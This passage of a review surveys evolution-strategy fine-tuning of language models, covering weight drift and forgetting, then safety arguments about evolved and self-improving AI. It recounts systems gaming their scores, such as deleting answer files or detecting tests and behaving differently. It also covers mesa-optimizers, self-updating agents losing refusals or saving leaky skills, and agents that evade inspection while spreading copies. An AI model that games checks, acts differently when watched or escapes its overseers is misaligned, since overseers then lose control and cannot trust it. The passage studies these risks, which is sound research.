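Qiu and colleagues had found low KL divergence with the evolution strategy, which seems to conflict with this forgetting, but they measured it on short questions much like the ones in training. Hoy and colleagues also found that Countdown training changed the model's Countdown answers less with the evolution strategy than with GRPO, with average divergences of 0.21 and 0.38. On other tasks, the evolution strategy changed the answers more. Training on mathematics, for example, shifted the model's chemistry answers by a median of 0.31, compared with 0.01 for GRPO.

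The average shift on untrained tasks, divided by the shift on the trained task, was 0.53 for the evolution strategy and 0.23 for GRPO. Each method had only three runs, though, and the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.11. In one GRPO run, however, training on chemistry shifted the answers to reading questions by 4.4, more than any single shift with the evolution strategy.

### The random-walk law

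The distance the evolution strategy moves the weights follows a simple formula. As the analysis of small populations showed, almost all of an update is random sideways movement. Its length is about α√(d/N), where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of copies, so its squared length is α²d/N. Hoy and colleagues treat the score as completely flat, which leaves only this movement, and add it up over a whole run. Updates from different rounds point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up. After T rounds,

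squared drift = α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with d = 4.02 billion weights. The square root of the formula gives the predicted distances below.

| Total rounds | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO's distance after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

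The evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. The formula predicts how far the evolution strategy moves them to within 1%, without any information about the tasks. The weights would have moved about as far if the scores had been replaced with random numbers. In a separate 500-round run on a single task, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction for both Qwen and Llama.

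Qiu and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in their own models. They suggested that the changes looked random because most of them didn't harm performance on the trained task. This explanation doesn't cover how the changes affect other tasks.

Hoy and colleagues tested that by moving a model's weights in different directions and measuring its accuracy on MMLU and IFEval. Moving them in the evolution strategy's direction reduced accuracy about as much as moving them in a random one. GRPO's direction reduced accuracy more over the same distance, but GRPO moves the weights only about a hundredth as far as the evolution strategy does. The difference in harm is therefore much smaller than the difference in distance.

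### Was the setup too narrow?

In their August 2026 paper, Ba and colleagues also objected that Abdi and colleagues had trained only one model on one task, with a small training set, and had tested its older abilities on only one benchmark. Ba and colleagues argued that the model may have overfitted, meaning it adapted too closely to its few training problems.

They trained three models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and a fourth on harder mathematics. The evolution strategy again moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, by 1.9% to 4.2% of the original weight vector's length. The table averages the models' results on tasks outside the mathematics training, including science, programming and commonsense questions. Each cell gives the percentage scores for the original model, the evolution strategy and GRPO, in that order.

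| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 / 35.2 / 35.9 | 77.0 / 77.8 / 76.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3 / 38.8 / 39.6 | 74.7 / 76.9 / 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 / 53.3 / 54.7 | 80.0 / 80.2 / 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.9 / 44.0 / 45.6 | 89.6 / 89.3 / 89.0 |

These averages show no general collapse. The first model is the one Abdi and colleagues used. Its accuracy on commonsense questions, the task here closest to HellaSwag, went from 60.6% to 60.7%. Large drift evidently doesn't always cause broad forgetting. Ba and colleagues also conclude that the evolution strategy preserves abilities better than GRPO, but this holds only when the model gets many attempts. On a single attempt, GRPO did better on all four models.

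Overfitting is a reasonable explanation for the earlier losses, and it could also explain Hoy and colleagues' results, because both groups trained on just 200 problems per task. But Ba and colleagues changed the training data, the tests and other settings together, so an experiment that varied only the number of training problems would be more convincing. They also did not test on MMLU, where Hoy and colleagues found the clearest loss. Ba and colleagues concede that the evolution strategy may preserve abilities inconsistently across tasks and repeated updates, which matters most for a model that has to keep learning after release.

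### Reducing the drift

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 rounds per task instead of 100, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, stopping at round 200 instead of 500 would have barely reduced accuracy on Countdown, and by the formula it would have left the weights about 37% closer to their starting point. However, stopping early sacrifices accuracy if the model is still improving on the task.

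A larger population shortens the random part of each update. Quadrupling N halves the distance, but reducing Hoy and colleagues' 87 to GRPO's 1 would take about 230,000 copies per round instead of 30. Smaller steps help as well, though they also slow down learning. If useful progress per round is proportional to α, total progress is P = αT, and substituting this into the formula gives

squared drift = P²d/(NT)

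NT is the total number of copies scored. Halving the distance for the same progress therefore takes four times as many copies, whether they come from larger populations or from more rounds with smaller steps. Abdi, Hoy, Ba and their colleagues all measured forgetting with populations of about 30 copies, so their results don't show how much a larger population would help.

Another option is to undo part of the drift after training. Ba and colleagues reset the smallest weight changes to zero, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly the same until they had removed a large majority of the changes. In the 7-billion-weight model, resetting 93% of the changes reduced the total distance the weights had moved by about 40%. These results don't show whether resetting would also restore lost abilities.

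The formula also suggests reducing d, the number of values the search can change. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *HYPER-ES* for a model with about half a billion weights. They first ran GRPO ten times for seven steps each, on different groups of problems, to get ten promising directions. CMA-ES then searched over 960 numbers that determine how to combine those directions in different parts of the model.

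The method averaged 57.1% on four arithmetic tests, compared with 56.2% for ordinary GRPO training with LoRA. Replacing the GRPO directions with random ones lowered the average to 47.6%, so a small search space is useful only if it contains good solutions. The method needs backpropagation to find its directions, so it loses much of the memory saving that makes evolution strategies attractive. Gu and colleagues designed it partly to prevent drift, but their main results cover accuracy on mathematics, not the loss of other abilities.

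### Do refusals survive?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and later drift could damage this training. None of the papers cited here tests whether models still refuse such requests after training with an evolution strategy. A basic test would be to train copies of the same model on Countdown with each method, then compare how often they refuse harmful requests and how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

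Existing results support guesses either way about whether guardrails survive training with an evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues expect them to survive because they saw no cheating when they tested the evolution strategy. The random-walk results give a reason to doubt this, since a weight change that doesn't affect Countdown could still weaken a refusal. Accuracy benchmarks can't settle the question, because different abilities can change in different directions. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the model lost general knowledge while its measured ability to follow instructions rose slightly.

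## Safety arguments about evolved systems (2018–2026)

A score can leave out things such as refusals. The oldest safety argument about evolved systems is that a search will exploit such omissions.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of this and other surprises. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by the height of the block that had started lowest. Some of the new winners had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high and improved their scores almost tenfold.

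GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the code then gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors.

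Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system tested the new program in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to do them only some of the time, so a program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each family line and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

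Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories don't show how often such failures occur. Still, the failures surprised experienced contributors.

The best reply is that these problems are not specific to evolution. Gradient training also produces models that exploit badly chosen scores, as GRPO did in the experiment that rewarded short answers, and Lehman and colleagues connect their stories to reward hacking across AI. What a candidate can access seems to matter more than how the search works. GenProg's candidate could delete the answer files because it ran on the same machine as the test, and a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine could defeat its check for a similar reason. A language model trained by gradients to operate a computer has the same opportunity.

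Evolution has a distinctive bias towards whatever survives copying. Evolved programs often fill up with junk code that does nothing. Most mutations to working code do harm, but if 90% of a program is junk, a mutation at a random place has only a 10% chance of hitting working code. The junk therefore spreads even though nobody rewarded it.

An unwanted trait can also persist because it is tied to a useful one. In one experiment, digital organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours but harmed themselves. When the researchers increased the harm, most populations soon stopped releasing it, but some kept doing so in every repeat of the run. In those populations, the genes for releasing the substance often overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other.

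### Goals that nobody specified

A search could also produce a system that pursues a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that do well by an objective stored inside it. A training program is an optimizer in this sense. Most of the networks it produces probably aren't, but a network that plans would be, and they call such a network a mesa-optimizer. The argument then runs as follows:

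1. Training selects networks by what they do and never checks what they are aiming for.
2. On some tasks, a network that plans does better than one that follows fixed habits.
3. Many different aims lead to the same behaviour during training.
4. When conditions change, those aims can come apart, and the network may pursue the wrong one competently.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned the second goal will still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

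Human beings are the usual evidence that this can happen. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and it produced brains that plan. But few people care how common their genes are, and many decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues give this example limited weight, calling it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that this is possible. They say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood.

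Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, has objected that evolution is a poor model of how AI is trained. Evolution adjusts genomes, which are too small to specify a brain and can only set up a way of learning and some built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating. A person's aims then form during life under those rewards. Gradient training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network whose aims are in question, and does so after each batch of examples. Pope also argues that people who use birth control learned their aims in the modern world, not on the savannah, so they are unlike an agent that learned in one maze and then had to act in another.

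If this is right, the example of humans is weak evidence about systems trained by gradient descent. The argument about the red doors is unaffected, because it does not rely on evolution.

Whether the objection applies to evolutionary training depends on what evolves. An evolution strategy that fine-tunes a language model changes the weights directly, so in the respect Pope cares about, it is much more like gradient training than like human evolution. The objection is weaker when evolution produces a learning rule, a reward function or the training code, as with the maze robots that learned where the reward was, AutoML-Zero, or the hyperagents that wrote rewards for a simulated robot. Selection then acts on a learning process, and the system's eventual behavior depends on what it learns, much as in people.

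An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune shows how this can go wrong on a small scale. They evolved networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the objects at random every generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answer, but they always presented food and poison alternately. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Shuffling the order fixed the problem. Selection for learning had produced networks that learned the wrong thing, although they were far too simple to have goals in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

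### Control against creativity

Open-ended search makes it even harder to predict what a system will aim for, because the designer gives up the fixed goal too. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants, from the explicit incentives, which the search rewards, and the agent incentives, which the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive translates the ideal objective directly, as accuracy does for an image classifier, but in open-ended search it is often only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy.

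Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard the gap between incentives and aims as purely a danger. If humans had only maximised reproduction, there would be little art, justice or friendship, and they think nearly everything of moral worth came from our departing from evolution's incentive. That is a fair point about people, but it offers little reassurance about machines, because we approve of human values partly because they are ours. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how likely another evolved intelligence would be to come to share those values.

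Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, start from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, with its observer and its series of artifacts. Let Mₜ be what the observer has learned by time t, and h(A) the harm an artifact A would do. The estimated risk of a later artifact is

R = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and the artifact counts as safe if R is at most some threshold ε. A safety check fails over time if one future artifact is below the threshold and a still later one is above it. A system that passes a test today may therefore need testing again tomorrow.

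That much is sensible, but it doesn't follow from open-endedness. The definition requires later artifacts to be harder to predict, not more harmful. A program that invents new board games forever could meet it without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues concede a similar point about alignment, that novelty and learnability alone don't imply the failure they describe.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, a popular AI agent whose public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This fits the claim, but the result would look the same if nobody had checked the skills. FunSearch is a small counterexample, because its fixed program ruled out invalid cap sets with little computation and still let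 the search find new ones.

The proposed safeguards mostly limit the search or watch it:

- Cheap monitors check every artifact and pass doubtful ones to more capable monitors or to people.
- The search stays close to behaviours already known to be safe.
- A budget limits how much more complex each artifact can be than the last, so that people can keep up.
- The overseers adapt along with the system they oversee.

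Hughes and colleagues likewise suggest borrowing methods for safe exploration from reinforcement learning. But staying close to known behaviour can keep a search from finding a solution. Novelty search solved its hard maze by trying behaviours that a cautious search would have avoided. Inspecting a network's internals might help, but the two skull networks were organised very differently despite producing the same output, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect newly invented architectures to be harder to interpret.

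Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a good test, in which a MAP-Elites search must find excellent solutions for some cells of its grid without ever finding a high-scoring one for any cell on a forbidden list. They offered few confident recommendations, and Sheth and colleagues present their own list as research directions rather than complete solutions. Most of the direct evidence about safeguards comes from more modest systems, language-model agents that update themselves as they work.

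### Safety lost while agents improve

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* to describe harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They tested agents that retrained their own models, stored memories, wrote tools or rearranged their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow to answer a request). Few of these methods keep a population, so "evolution" here often just means repeated self-modification.

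Shao and colleagues gave two systems requests for harmful code. The first was an agent that had summarised strategies from three rounds of fixing software faults and kept them as memory. The second had used tree search to improve a workflow, scoring it only on programming exercises. The safeguards in the last column were short instructions for the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and for the workflow to pay attention to safety when choosing an answer.

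| What changed | Result | Before | After | After, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The losses are large, and the safeguards recover only part of them. But the workflow result may have a simple explanation. The original workflow made one attempt at each request, while the evolved one made three and picked the best. If one attempt ends in refusal 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts would all end in refusal 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts probably weren't fully independent, so this is only a rough match. Still, a workflow that selects any answer over a refusal would lose most of its refusals this way without becoming less safe in any other respect. The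 memory result has a similar weakness, since the agent had no memory before evolution, and any long block of coding advice might have made it refuse less.

A customer-service agent was a clearer example of learning the wrong lesson. It behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed.

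*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of self-updating by pairing each self-updating agent with an identical one that couldn't update. The agents worked through 48 sequences of ordinary office and household tasks, with no attacker. In nearly every comparison, the updating agents completed more of the later tasks, but they also committed safety failures that their partners avoided, such as disclosing information that a task didn't require. Das and colleagues had searched for tasks on which this would happen and kept tests that the fixed agent passed, so their results show that self-updates can cause failures, but not how often they do in normal use.

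Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied how harm spreads through saved skills, written procedures that an agent can reuse. In their example, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves the script as its standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup and gets one that also leaks the files. All 21 combinations of agent and updating method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session of harmless tasks. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious by design, so the study tests contamination rather than spontaneous drift.

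It also contains the strongest evidence for a safeguard. Mao and colleagues had one model score every new skill for risk and mark the dangerous parts. A second model could delete or narrow those parts but not add text. The system favoured useful, low-risk skills when retrieving skills, and retired any that kept causing harm. On one agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed fewer of the harmless tasks in that session. A gentler version cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept completion within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent.

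*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that safety is a burden, and that evolution removes burdens unless the score rewards keeping them. It calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation, too little to notice, adds up to a 40% loss after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61). That calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which tested agents every 20 steps, found that the success rate of attacks rose sharply early on and then mostly levelled off. No model returned to its original level of safety, and runs beyond 800 steps showed further decline.

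All these agents scored worse on safety measures that their updates didn't reward. None of the experiments tested the case that matters most for the last argument, in which a large population is bred with safety as part of the fitness function.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Evolution needs only copying, variation and differences in success, and AI systems could meet those conditions without anyone setting up an evolutionary search. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition between developers would act as natural selection on AI systems and give them the selfish drives of evolved animals.

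In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich replied that selection comes in more and less Darwinian forms. When intelligent people choose what to copy with a purpose in mind, the result needn't resemble a wild animal. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry prefers to compare AI systems to dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He thinks developers could select AI systems for helpfulness and non-aggression in the same way, even in a fiercely competitive market.

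*Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026 by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as they do with AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever gets copied spreads. AI could evolve faster than animals, because systems can pass on what they have learned and improve their own design without waiting for lucky mutations. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the three recommend that people keep "absolute and complete" centralized control of AI reproduction.

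The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things. The breeder scenario is roughly what he calls domestication. The two sides still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of the copying, and how far breeding can be trusted while people keep that control.

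There are historical examples on both sides, several of which Ecoffet and colleagues had already listed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest. The fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, whereas nobody chose which of the released toads would breed. This difference favours Boudry and Friederich's argument as long as developers choose which systems reproduce.

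Breeding can fail even then, because breeders select on what they can observe. Ofria acted as a breeder when he controlled which programs reproduced and selected against a single trait, but the programs evolved to suppress it during the test. The organisms whose costly genes overlapped with essential ones also kept a trait despite selection against it. Dogs are easier to judge because they can't distinguish a test from ordinary life nearly as reliably as a program that recognises its inputs.

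Control doesn't have to be complete to eliminate a tendency that has only a small copying advantage. In an invented example, 1% of the AI agents in use have a tendency to get themselves copied, which gives them 10% more copies per round than the rest. Without intervention, they make up half the population after about 48 rounds, whether or not anyone wants them. If inspectors find and remove a fraction r of them each round, their relative growth becomes 1.1 × (1 − r). This is below 1 when r is above about 9%, and the tendency then dies out. For a variant that doubled its copies each round, inspectors would have to catch more than half. If the agents evolve to behave well during inspection, r falls toward zero, however strict the rules on copying are.
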